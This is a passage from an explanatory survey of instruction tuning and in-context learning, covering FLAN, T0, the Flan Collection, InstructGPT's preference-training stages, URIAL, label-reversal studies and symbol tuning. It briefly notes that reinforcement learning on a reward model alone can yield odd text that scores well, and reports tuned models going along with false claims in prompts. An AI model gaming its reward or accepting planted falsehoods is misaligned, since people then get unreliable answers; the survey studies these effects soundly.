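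To see why, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify neighbouring squares from the model's internal activity. The probe worked equally well with and without solved puzzles in the prompt, so the examples had not improved the model's map of the squares, but they had changed where in its activity the map was stored. Relative to erasing an unrelated part of the activity of the same size, erasing the map harmed predictions more when the prompt included solved puzzles. The model was therefore relying on the map more when it had examples.

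This is neither task recognition nor task learning as Pan and colleagues define them, because the solved puzzles contain no facts about the new grid and the model had already extracted those facts without help. The erasure test is good evidence that the map matters, but the comparison with an unrelated part does not rule out that other task-relevant information was stored in the same place. The same kind of prompt, with complete solved cases from other settings, also improved results on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, on web-browsing tasks and on the board game Othello.

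## How instruction tuning works and what it did to the scores

Examples in a prompt show a base model what kind of answer to give and which labels to choose from. An instruction can convey the same things in a sentence, but a base model often fails to follow it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3, when asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, wrote three more story requests instead. Developers use instruction tuning to correct this, and hope the effect will carry over to tasks outside the tuning data.

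### The procedure

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, built Google's FLAN from a base model with 137 billion weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect tasks. They took 62 public datasets that already had correct answers and sorted them into 12 clusters by type, such as translation, sentiment, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).
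2. Write templates. For each dataset they wrote ten wordings that turn an item into an instruction. Up to three of the ten reverse the task, for example by asking for a film review that expresses a given sentiment.
3. Train on the responses. The model receives the instruction, and training raises the probability of the correct response.
4. Test on a type of task that the training left out.

A template is a sentence with gaps. This one for natural language inference comes from T0, a similar project, and the example filling its gaps is invented.

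```
Dataset item
  premise:    A woman is repairing a bicycle outside a shop.
  hypothesis: The shop is closed.
  label:      1   (0 = follows, 1 = undecided, 2 = contradicts)

Template
  If {premise} is true, is it also true that {hypothesis}?

Training pair
  instruction: If "A woman is repairing a bicycle outside a shop." is true,
               is it also true that "The shop is closed."?
  response:    maybe
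```

The quantity that training reduces is the usual prediction error, but summed over the response only:

loss = −Σ log P(token *j* of the response, given the instruction and the response's earlier tokens)

If the model gives "maybe" a probability of 0.1, the loss on this item is 2.30. If training raises the probability to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.36. By convention, the instruction's own tokens do not count towards the loss, because the aim is to answer instructions, not to write them. In a doctoral thesis, *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, Shi (2025) counted them as well, and this helped most when the training set was small or paired long instructions with short responses. The models then fitted their training responses less closely and predicted new responses better.

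FLAN's instruction tuning took less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining. Wei and colleagues used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset to stop the large ones from dominating. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, they listed the permitted answers after the question. This deals with a problem Holtzman and colleagues described, in which a model spreads its probability over wordings that are not among the options.

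A model tuned on one inference dataset and tested on another is still doing a familiar task, so Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning had included nothing from its cluster. They had to tune a separate model for each cluster they tested, which makes FLAN a family of models. When testing inference, they also left the paraphrase datasets out of the tuning, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is a similar task.

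### FLAN's scores against GPT-3's

The table compares FLAN with its base model and with GPT-3 on held-out clusters. FLAN's scores are averages over up to ten templates. All scores are percent correct, except those for translation, which are in BLEU.

| Test | Base model, zero-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | FLAN, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, third round (inference) | 39.3 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 42.8 |
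| CB (inference) | 42.9 | 46.4 | 82.1 | 64.1 | 82.6 |
| ARC, harder part (science questions) | 42.0 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 61.7 | 63.7 |
| StoryCloze (choose a story's ending) | 79.5 | 83.2 | 87.7 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| English to French | 11.2 | 25.2 | 32.6 | 32.9 | 33.9 |
| HellaSwag (choose a passage's ending) | 57.0 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 56.4 | 59.4 |
| Winogrande (work out a pronoun) | 68.3 | 70.2 | 77.7 | 67.3 | 72.3 |

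With no examples, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. Those counts use the template that did best on development data, so Perez and colleagues' objection to tuned prompts applies to them, but the averages in the table show much the same pattern.

On some tasks, instruction tuning raised scores about as much as giving the base model examples did. Five examples raised the base model's English-to-French score from 11.2 to 31.5, and FLAN reached 32.9 with none. On SST-2, the film review test, five examples raised the base model's score from 51.0% to 92.3%, and FLAN scored 92.6% with none. The base model could already translate and judge sentiment, and either method got it to do so. On the harder ARC questions and StoryCloze, FLAN without examples did clearly better than GPT-3 with them.

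Instruction tuning did not improve scores on HellaSwag or Winogrande, whose questions are written as unfinished text. Across seven tasks of this kind, FLAN beat its base model on only three. Pretraining already teaches a model to continue text, so an instruction to do it is redundant.

Examples still helped after tuning, most of all on tasks where the form of the answer is hard to guess, such as translation and factual questions. On CB, they also reduced the standard deviation between templates from 14.7 points to 4.4, so the wording of the instruction mattered less. Wei and colleagues report that examples improved the average for every cluster, but in their detailed results FLAN averaged 2 to 4 points lower with examples on all three rounds of ANLI.

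Scores on held-out task clusters rose as the researchers added clusters to the tuning mix, and had not levelled off at seven. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one raised scores by almost 10%. Writing ten templates per dataset instead of one made almost no difference, which surprised the researchers, since they had written the extra templates to stop the model from depending on particular wordings.

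Instruction tuning improved scores on held-out tasks for models with 68 billion and 137 billion weights but lowered them for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had enough left to learn to follow instructions in general.

### T0 and the small models

T0 contradicted that finding within weeks. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) started from the 11-billion-weight version of Google's T5 and held out four types of task from a single tuned model: inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the end of a passage, and telling apart the senses of a word. Without examples, T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, at one sixteenth of its size. The exceptions were HellaSwag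 and Winogrande, as for FLAN. Removing the instruction from the HellaSwag prompts raised T0's median score from 33.65% to 57.93%. Tuning also improved a version with only 3 billion weights.

Sanh and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. T5 began its pretraining by filling in words missing from a text, which several studies have found to be a more effective start than predicting the next word. Their templates were also more varied, because 36 people from the research community wrote prompts in whatever style they liked. One prompt is written as if by a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions. Unlike Wei and colleagues, they found that using more templates per dataset helped. Because T0 and FLAN differed in both pretraining and templates, comparing their results cannot show which difference mattered.

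Some of T0's lead over GPT-3 comes from GPT-3's sensitivity to wording. Sanh and colleagues tested GPT-3 with ten prompts on RTE, another inference test. The prompt from the GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%, below the published 63.5%, and the other nine had a median of 52.96%, barely above guessing.

### Examples inside the training prompts

T0's training prompts contained an instruction and no examples. Google's next tuned model, Flan-PaLM (2022), started from PaLM and was trained on 1,836 tasks, using a mix of prompts with examples, without examples, and with a request for a chain of thought. Tuning raised scores by an average of 9.4%, according to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of such systems. The task count is not comparable with FLAN's 62 datasets because each project defines a task differently.

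In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) measured what each ingredient of the new mix contributed by tuning a 3-billion-weight T5 model on the full mix and, separately, on versions with one ingredient missing. The table gives percentages on two sets of held-out tasks, MMLU (exam questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than people).

| Training mix | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, zero-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, few-shot |
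|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
| No prompts with examples | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 30.8 |
| No chain-of-thought prompts | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 30.0 |
| No reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 | 18.4 | 24.2 |
| The 2021 FLAN mix | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 28.3 |

Removing the prompts with examples from the tuning data lowered the few-shot MMLU score by 13.7 points. The resulting model did worse with examples than without them, so tuning on instructions alone had taught it a way of responding that examples disrupted. The model tuned on the 2021 mix also did worse with examples.

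Longpre and colleagues found that making as little as 5% of the training prompts few-shot improved zero-shot scores, and that adding 10% of zero-shot prompts improved few-shot scores. They had expected training with examples to raise few-shot scores but lower zero-shot ones. The best proportion of few-shot prompts was anywhere between 10% and 90%. These results come from small T5 models, so they may not hold to the same degree for Flan-PaLM.

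Reversed tasks also helped, but only on tasks the model had not trained on. Without them, its zero-shot score on training tasks stayed at 73.8%, while its MMLU score fell by nearly 9 points. Similarly, scores on familiar tasks peaked at about 200 training tasks, while MMLU scores kept rising up to the full 1,836 in all but the smallest model. Each doubling of the number of tasks added a roughly constant gain, so each further gain of the same size required about twice as many tasks.

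### InstructGPT

FLAN and T0 learned from datasets that researchers had built for other purposes. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used requests that customers had typed into its service, together with some that its contractors wrote, including prompts with examples. There was often no single correct answer to train on, so Ouyang and colleagues relied on people's judgements, in three stages:

1. Demonstrations. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 such prompts.
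2. A reward model. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. OpenAI trained a separate model to give each response a number, so that better responses got higher numbers.
3. Reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

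The reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt:

loss = −log σ(reward of the preferred response − reward of the other)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives the preferred response 2 and the other 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it swaps these scores, σ(−1) is 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

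In the third stage, chasing the reward alone could produce strange text that happens to score well. The full objective therefore has two more terms:

objective = reward − β × log(P(response) now ÷ P(response) after stage 1) + γ × log P(pretraining text)

The second term penalises the model for behaving very differently from how it did after the first stage. The third rewards it for continuing to predict ordinary text well. The constants β and γ set the strength of these two terms.

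Contractors preferred responses from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from plain GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just adapted to the tastes of the people who trained it.

In a fairer comparison, GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, and evaluators still preferred InstructGPT's output 71% of the time. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the team used the text that led to the highest rewards. They put the same text before every request, so the prompt did not contain examples of the user's own task, as the prompts in Brown and colleagues' tests did. Tuning therefore beat one good general-purpose prompt, but a prompt written for each task might have narrowed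 the gap.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, using about a million examples from each. On customers' requests, these models did about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time, despite FLAN's high scores on research tests, and to the T0 model 79% of the time. About 57% of the requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification and question answering, which dominate research datasets.

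InstructGPT also scored below GPT-3 on some tests. Reinforcement learning without the third term lowered its scores on SQuAD 2.0 and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. Adding the third term reduced all of these losses and raised the HellaSwag score slightly above GPT-3's, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on the other three. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss in some skills that comes with making a model more useful in others.

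### Do tuned models understand the instructions?

Wei and colleagues interpret FLAN's results to mean that the model learned to follow instructions, and so can do a new task from its description. Sanh and colleagues say only that prompts are a convenient format for training on many tasks and that such training helps on held-out tasks. They take no position on why it helps.

Their caution was partly a response to Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*. Webson and Pavlick trained several models on small numbers of inference examples, with more than 30 templates and 13 sets of answer words. Some templates described the task correctly, some described a different task, and some had nothing to do with any task. A later paper, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), lists prompts of all three kinds:

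| Kind | Text placed with the sentences |
|---|---|
| Instructive | Based on the previous passage, is it true that "{sentence 2}"? |
| Misleading | Does the previous paragraph start with "the"? |
| Irrelevant | Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. |

The models often learned just as fast with misleading and irrelevant templates as with correct ones. The answer words mattered more than the meaning of the template. These results seriously challenge the idea that a prompt works because the model understands it as an instruction.

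Webson and Pavlick's finding is less damaging to the claim about tuned models. Their models had labelled examples to learn from, which can identify the task without the instruction. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, so the model depends more on the instruction. Webson and Pavlick describe their own zero-shot evidence on instruction-tuned models as mixed.

Wei and colleagues ran a more direct test by removing the instructions from FLAN's training data. One model was trained on only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. Another was trained with a label before each input, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". The table shows the average zero-shot score over four held-out clusters.

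| Training prompts | Test prompts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | Full instructions | 55.2 |
| Task and dataset name | Task and dataset name | 47.0 |
| Task and dataset name | Full instructions | 46.6 |
| Inputs and outputs only | Full instructions | 37.3 |

Training on many tasks without instructions does not explain FLAN's scores, since the model trained that way scored by far the lowest. But that model first saw instructions in the test, which put it at a disadvantage regardless of what FLAN had understood. The comparison with a model trained on task names is fairer, and there full-sentence instructions raised the score by about 8 points. A task name is itself a crude instruction, however, so this comparison shows that wording matters but not how much of the wording the model uses. On inference, the model trained on task names scored higher than FLAN, 60.2 to 56.2,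 mainly because of a high score on CB, which has only 56 questions.

A tuned model could also do well by using only parts of a prompt. FLAN's prompts list the permitted answers, and the inputs show what kind of text to expect. Min and colleagues found that small models benefit from seeing the possible answers and the kind of input in examples, even when the labels are wrong.

InstructGPT provides some evidence of a broader skill, because it answered questions about code and followed instructions in other languages, although both were rare in its tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues chose prompts to illustrate this and did not measure how often it worked. They also noticed that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. InstructGPT could also follow an instruction that made no sense. When a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed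 theories about the benefits.

### How new were the held-out tasks?

Doing well on a held-out task is only impressive if the task differs from those used in tuning. Wei and colleagues admit that sorting datasets into clusters is partly subjective, and Sanh and colleagues call the categories "fuzzy". For example, when Wei and colleagues held out inference, the tuning mix still contained BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Deciding whether a passage supports "yes" is close to deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The exam questions in MMLU were new in content, but their format was familiar because the tuning mix that Longpre and colleagues used contained plenty of other multiple-choice questions.

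A task held out from instruction tuning may still have appeared in the pretraining text. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which amounts to direct training on question answering. Wei and colleagues searched FLAN's pretraining text for runs of words from the tests, as OpenAI had done for GPT-3, and found no sign that overlap had raised most of the scores. But a search for matching words cannot detect whether the model had seen similar kinds of question.

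Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, measured how scores depend on the similarity between tuning tasks and test tasks. They tuned Llama 2 13B on 37 of FLAN's tasks and subtracted the score for guessing from each result. The model did best on tasks from its tuning data, less well on other tasks of the same types, and worst on tasks outside all of FLAN's clusters, such as logic puzzles and school mathematics. These groups also differ in difficulty, so the researchers then fixed two inference tasks as targets and varied the tuning tasks. Scores fell as the tuning tasks became less similar to the target. With only two targets, the trend was not statistically significant, but it was in the same direction as the first result. Success on a held-out cluster therefore depends partly on how similar the closest tuning tasks are to it.

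### Three examples instead of tuning

If tuning mostly teaches a model how to respond, a good prompt might do the same for a base model. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a method they published in 2024. It uses the same prompt for every request, made up of general instructions and three example requests with well-written answers in the style of a helpful assistant. They reported that base models given this prompt produced results comparable to those of tuned models in English. They also found that tuning mainly changes the probabilities of words related to style and safety warnings, and has little effect on what the model knows.

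A reply by another group found that URIAL still trailed tuned models on standard tests, and that its results depended heavily on the examples in the prompt and on how the software picked each token. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) describes this exchange and reports its own comparison on newer and smaller models. The comparison used 800 general requests and 200 unsafe ones, and GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5. The quality score is the average for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement.

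| Model | Quality: base, no examples | Quality: base with URIAL | Quality: tuned | Safety: base, no examples | Safety: base with URIAL | Safety: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 1.95 | 4.79 | 4.93 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 2.08 | 4.98 | 5.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 2.39 | 3.51 | 4.53 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 | 2.88 | 3.23 | 1.63 |

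Three examples helped EuroLLM 9B almost as much as tuning did, but for Llama 3.1 8B they closed about a third of the gap to the tuned version. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest that the difference lies in the tuning, because Meta also trained its Llama models on people's preferences, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and EuroLLM's developers did not. If so, examples can replace tuning more easily when it doesn't include preference training. However, the two model families also differ in their pretraining, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

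On Llama 3.1 8B, URIAL and tuning differed most in depth, where URIAL scored 3.16 and the tuned model 4.51. The gap in clarity was smaller, at 4.49 against 4.92. A model judge may reward long answers, so some of the difference could reflect length rather than quality.

The examples improved safety most. The two larger base models scored about 2 on unsafe requests without examples and nearly 5 with URIAL, level with the tuned versions. A base model has evidently learned enough about careful refusals to produce them when prompted with a few lines of text. The effect was less reliable in other languages. In Spanish, the safety score of Llama 3.1 8B with URIAL fell by 1.24 points.

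Small models needed tuning more than large ones. The average quality score was 1.23 points lower for the smaller models than for the larger ones with URIAL, but only 0.72 points lower with tuning. The tuned Llama 3.2 1B scored more than twice as high as its base version. All four models read from left to right, as FLAN's did, so the harm that Wei and colleagues found from tuning small models does not always occur, at least for answering everyday requests.

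The larger tuned models also scored as well across languages as in English, averaging 4.45 both in English alone and over English, Spanish and French together. The two base models with URIAL fell from 4.06 in English to 3.98 over the three languages. Ponce and Etchegoyhen report a larger drop because they give the English average as 4.27, which is the score of EuroLLM 9B alone.

### Can a tuned model do tasks that examples cannot unlock?

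URIAL's tests concern the quality of answers to everyday requests, while Bigoulaeva and colleagues asked whether tuning extends the range of tasks a model can do. They tuned 90 models, starting from Llama 2 and Mistral base models with 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and compared each with its base model given examples in the prompt. They ranked the tasks by score for the tuned and base models, and the rankings were significantly correlated. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, the tuned models did better than guessing only where the base model with examples also did.

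In another experiment, they tuned some models to write their own examples of a task before answering, then gave only those examples to the base model as a few-shot prompt. The base model's scores suggested that the tuned models had identified new tasks from the instructions well enough to illustrate them.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuned models have the same limits as their base models, set by the pretraining data. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because some tasks are easier than others for any model. Two versions of one model would therefore do well and badly on similar tasks even if tuning had added new skills. The BIG-Bench result is more relevant, because the researchers looked for a task that only the tuned model could do and found none. But it covers only six tasks and models of at most 13 billion weights, tuned on short answers to 37 ordinary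 datasets. It does not cover reasoning models, so it does not show how much they can learn after pretraining.

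## How instruction-tuned models use examples

After instruction tuning, models could do many tasks without the examples that base models had needed. People still put examples in prompts, often to get the model to do something it would not do by default, such as copy their writing style or sort messages into their own categories. Whether a tuned model uses these examples better or worse than its base model depends largely on whether the examples agree with what the model has already learned.

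### Reversed labels after tuning

In tests with reversed labels, Jerry Wei and colleagues found that PaLM followed the examples 69% of the time. They ran the same tests on Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. Tuning helped when the labels were "foo" and "bar". The gain was largest for the smallest model, with 8 billion weights, which beat its base version by 9.6% and almost matched the 62-billion-weight base model. But when every label in the examples was reversed, no Flan-PaLM model followed the reversed rule more often than chance.

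They conclude that tuning makes a model better at learning what an arbitrary label stands for, but strengthens its reliance on the normal meanings of words even more. This is probably because the examples in Flan-PaLM's training prompts used ordinary words with their ordinary meanings as labels, so training never penalised the model for relying on those meanings.

One tuned model, however, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from the InstructGPT family, followed reversed labels most of the time. Its accuracy fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. It followed the reversal more than the original GPT-3 did, but this does not show that OpenAI's tuning helped, because the researchers could not tell whether the two models came from the same base.

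*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on eight classification tasks. The table gives accuracy with eight examples. A lower score in the last two columns means the model followed the reversed examples more. On tasks with three or four labels, "reversed" means that each label was replaced with the next one.

| Task | Normal labels: base | Normal labels: tuned | Reversed labels: base | Reversed labels: tuned |
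|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.9 | 92.5 | 37.4 | 47.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.2 | 93.7 | 41.1 | 48.4 |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 75.2 | 66.8 | 34.6 | 53.7 |
| AG News (news topics) | 87.9 | 85.6 | 38.0 | 43.9 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 77.3 | 78.4 | 60.1 | 71.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 71.1 | 64.6 | 54.4 | 44.7 |
| SNLI (inference) | 70.4 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 53.9 |
| MNLI (inference) | 71.3 | 77.6 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
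| Average | 79.7 | 79.3 | 47.2 | 52.8 |

The two versions were equally accurate with normal labels. Reversing the labels lowered the base model's accuracy by about 32 points and the tuned model's by about 26. Tuning again made the model less responsive to reversed labels, but the effect was modest and did not appear on every task.

Krishna Kumar draws a stronger conclusion, that models of this size cannot flip their labels at all. This conclusion rests on a measure that counts answers matching both the true label and the reversed one, which is always zero because no answer can match both. On SST-2, the base model gave the reversed label 62.6% of the time. Every prompt also began with an instruction to classify the review as positive or negative, which the reversed examples contradict. A model trained to follow instructions may give these examples less weight, so the gap may partly reflect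 how closely the model follows instructions.

### Eliciting an ability or overriding a prior

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, argue that researchers have been using one name for two different ways models use examples. Some examples elicit an ability the model already has, as when three translated phrases get a base model to translate a fourth. Others give the model information it could not have had, such as how one particular person answers survey questions, and the model has to move its predictions away from its prior to fit them. Sorensen and colleagues call this second ability in-context steerability.

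To measure it, they collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In many, the model has to predict one person's opinions or preferences from that person's earlier answers. In others, it has to produce the next number drawn from an unknown distribution, or another text of the same kind, such as a poem in a given form. They compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. Each prompt contained a description of the task and as many examples as fitted into 1,024 tokens. They tried three prompt formats with the tuned models and kept the best result, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the tuned models.

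| What they measured | Comparisons | Tuned model clearly worse | Tuned model clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability: accuracy on tasks with fixed options | 76 | 35 | 7 |
| Steerability: prediction error on free text | 144 | 117 | 2 |
| Ordinary capability tests: accuracy | 24 | 2 | 8 |

The difference was not significant in the remaining comparisons. Two of the seven gains in the first row came from predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, a task close to what preference training teaches.

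The counts don't measure how much tuning hurt. In predicting how individuals answered the World Values Survey, tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%. But its loss, the average negative log-probability of the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical probability it gave that answer fell from about 22% to about 2%. The tuned model was far too sure of its picks. Llama's loss rose only from 1.57 to 1.76 on the same task, so the damage depends on how the developer tuned the model.

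Examples also increased the variety of outputs more for base models than for tuned models. On 22 tasks with many valid answers, Sorensen and colleagues drew 100 outputs from each model and counted the distinct valid ones. Averaged over the three model families, base models produced about 6 from a description alone and 37 from three examples alone, while tuned models produced 12 and 22.

They suggest three possible explanations for the loss of steerability, and leave testing them to others:

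- Tuning may give a model very strong priors that examples struggle to override.
- Developers may optimise too heavily for tasks with a single right answer.
- Tuned models may have overfitted to particular benchmarks.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) bears on the first two explanations. It tests whether a model can produce random answers in stated proportions, and measures the distance between its output and the target, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. For OLMo 2, whose developers released the full training pipeline, the distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised instruction tuning, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Further pretraining on code did not cause a similar rise in another model, so additional training alone does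 not explain the increase. The rise fits both a strengthening prior and too much practice at giving one right answer. The prompts described the target proportions instead of giving examples, so the results support the explanations only indirectly.

### How a stronger prior delays learning

The earlier two-task illustration shows what the first explanation would mean for someone writing a prompt. Suppose that tuning cuts the model's prior probability that sentiment labels are reversed from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million and changes nothing else, so each reversed example still multiplies the odds of the reversed task by nine. The table gives the probability that the model calls a new, clearly good review "negative".

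| Reversed examples | Prior of 1 in 100 (base) | Prior of 1 in a million (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The tuned model needs seven examples instead of three. Someone who tried three would see no effect and might conclude that the model couldn't learn the rule.

A lower prior alone cannot explain why Flan-PaLM did not follow the reversal even when it was given 32 examples. As with GPT-3, each example would also have to count as weaker evidence. If a reversed example favoured the reversed task by only 1.5 to one, it would take 35 examples to overcome a prior of one in a million.

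### Where tuned models do better

Tuning tends to help when the examples agree with the prior. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) tested models on spotting posts and search results that advertise illegal goods and services. Each prompt contained 32 labelled examples chosen for their similarity to the text being classified. The tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen all had higher F1 scores than their base versions. The labels "illicit" and "benign" had their usual meanings, so the models had nothing to override. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to tuned models keeping to the permitted answers. These examples elicited an ability, in the terms of Sorensen and colleagues, so the two studies do not conflict.

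Wu and colleagues also changed the labels in prompts for a tuned Mistral model with 7 billion weights. With the labels removed, the model did worse with 32 examples than with none, and the share of harmless texts it flagged as illicit rose from 8% to 42%. With "illicit" and "benign" swapped, it did badly with fewer than 16 examples, but from 32 examples it did about as well as with normal labels, or slightly better. This is the delay expected from the illustration, although the tuned model did eventually learn the reversed rule. They did not run the swap on the base model, so we can't tell from this result how much of the delay came from tuning. When the task was to sort texts into 13 categories, the model never did as well with arbitrary labels as with meaningful ones.

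Tuning does not always help on familiar tasks either. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, every base model except the tiny Qwen3-0.6B beat its tuned version when the prompt included one worked example. Examples had inconsistent effects on the base models, raising Qwen3-8B's score from 52.1% to 72.4% but lowering that of a 3-billion-weight Llama from 62.1% to 46.4%. Those scores count a question as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeds, which rewards varied answers. If the comparison with tuned models used the same rule, some of the base models' lead may come from giving more varied answers.

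### Statements that contradict what a model knows

A prompt can also conflict with a model's prior by asserting something false. Two studies from 2026 mostly found that tuned models go along with such claims less than base models do, even though their training teaches them to do what the user asks.

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, wrote prompts that contradicted facts such as the sport Lionel Messi plays. In one version, they stated in a single sentence that he plays basketball. In the other, they wrote a short passage in which they described him as a professional basketball player, added that the NBA had drafted him and then repeated the claim. The table shows how often each model's answer followed the prompt.

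| Model | One sentence: base | One sentence: tuned | Passage: base | Passage: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made all three models far more likely to reject the bare claim but barely changed their response to the passage. As with reversed labels, more evidence in the prompt can lead a tuned model to accept what it would otherwise reject. But the passage is both more detailed and more repetitive than the bare claim, and the test does not separate the two effects.

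Users usually want a model to reject a bare falsehood, but not to resist an unusual labelling scheme they have deliberately set out in examples. A model that gives its prior more weight may do both.

Pandere and colleagues then looked for the parts of each network that determine whether the model follows the prompt or its stored knowledge. They focused on attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Most of the heads that mattered most in the base model also mattered most in the tuned one, with an overlap of 0.60 to 0.82, where 1 is identical. Disabling the five heads that carried the most information from the prompt lowered the base Gemma model's rate of following it by 83 points, while disabling five random heads in the later layers hardly changed it. The same intervention had smaller effects in the tuned models, which already seldom followed the one-sentence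 claim. Tuning apparently weakened an existing mechanism without removing it.

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, varied the wording more widely. They contradicted 3,462 facts in 19 ways, such as stating the falsehood outright or attributing it to an authority or the user's brother. Then they asked two yes-or-no questions, one about the true fact and one about the false claim, and counted the model as following the prompt only if both replies agreed with the false claim. They kept only facts that the model got right without the false claim in the prompt.

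Across the 16 models they analysed, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive ways to phrase a claim, while hedged claims and reports of someone else's belief were among the least. Tuned models mostly accepted false statements less often than their base versions, and larger Llama and Gemma models did so less often than smaller ones. Qwen3-8B was a clear exception, as its tuned version agreed with the prompt 18.1% more often than the base model. Tuning had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5 3B in the study by Pandere and colleagues, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the tuning recipe or the test, even within one developer's models.

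Du and colleagues attribute the general pattern to tuning that teaches models to give more weight to instructions and examples in the prompt. But such tuning seems to predict more agreement with the prompt, not less. A stronger prior for well-known facts is a simpler explanation, but their tests cannot confirm it.

### Training models to rely on the examples

If ordinary tuning data lets a model ignore the examples, different data might force it to use them. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) removed the instructions from training prompts and replaced the meaningful labels with arbitrary ones. This invented prompt shows the format.

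```
Input: The soup was cold and the waiter was rude.   Output: 7291
Input: We will definitely come back next summer.    Output: kettle
Input: Best meal I have had in years.               Output: kettle
Input: I waited an hour for a dry sandwich.         Output:
```

Only the examples indicate that the answer is "7291". The researchers trained Flan-PaLM models on 22 classification datasets in this form, with about 30,000 different symbols as labels, and tested them on 11 other datasets with new symbols. The table shows average accuracy before and after symbol tuning, with four examples of each label. Guessing would score 42.4%.

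| Flan-PaLM model | Instruction and normal labels | Normal labels only | Instruction and arbitrary labels | Arbitrary labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
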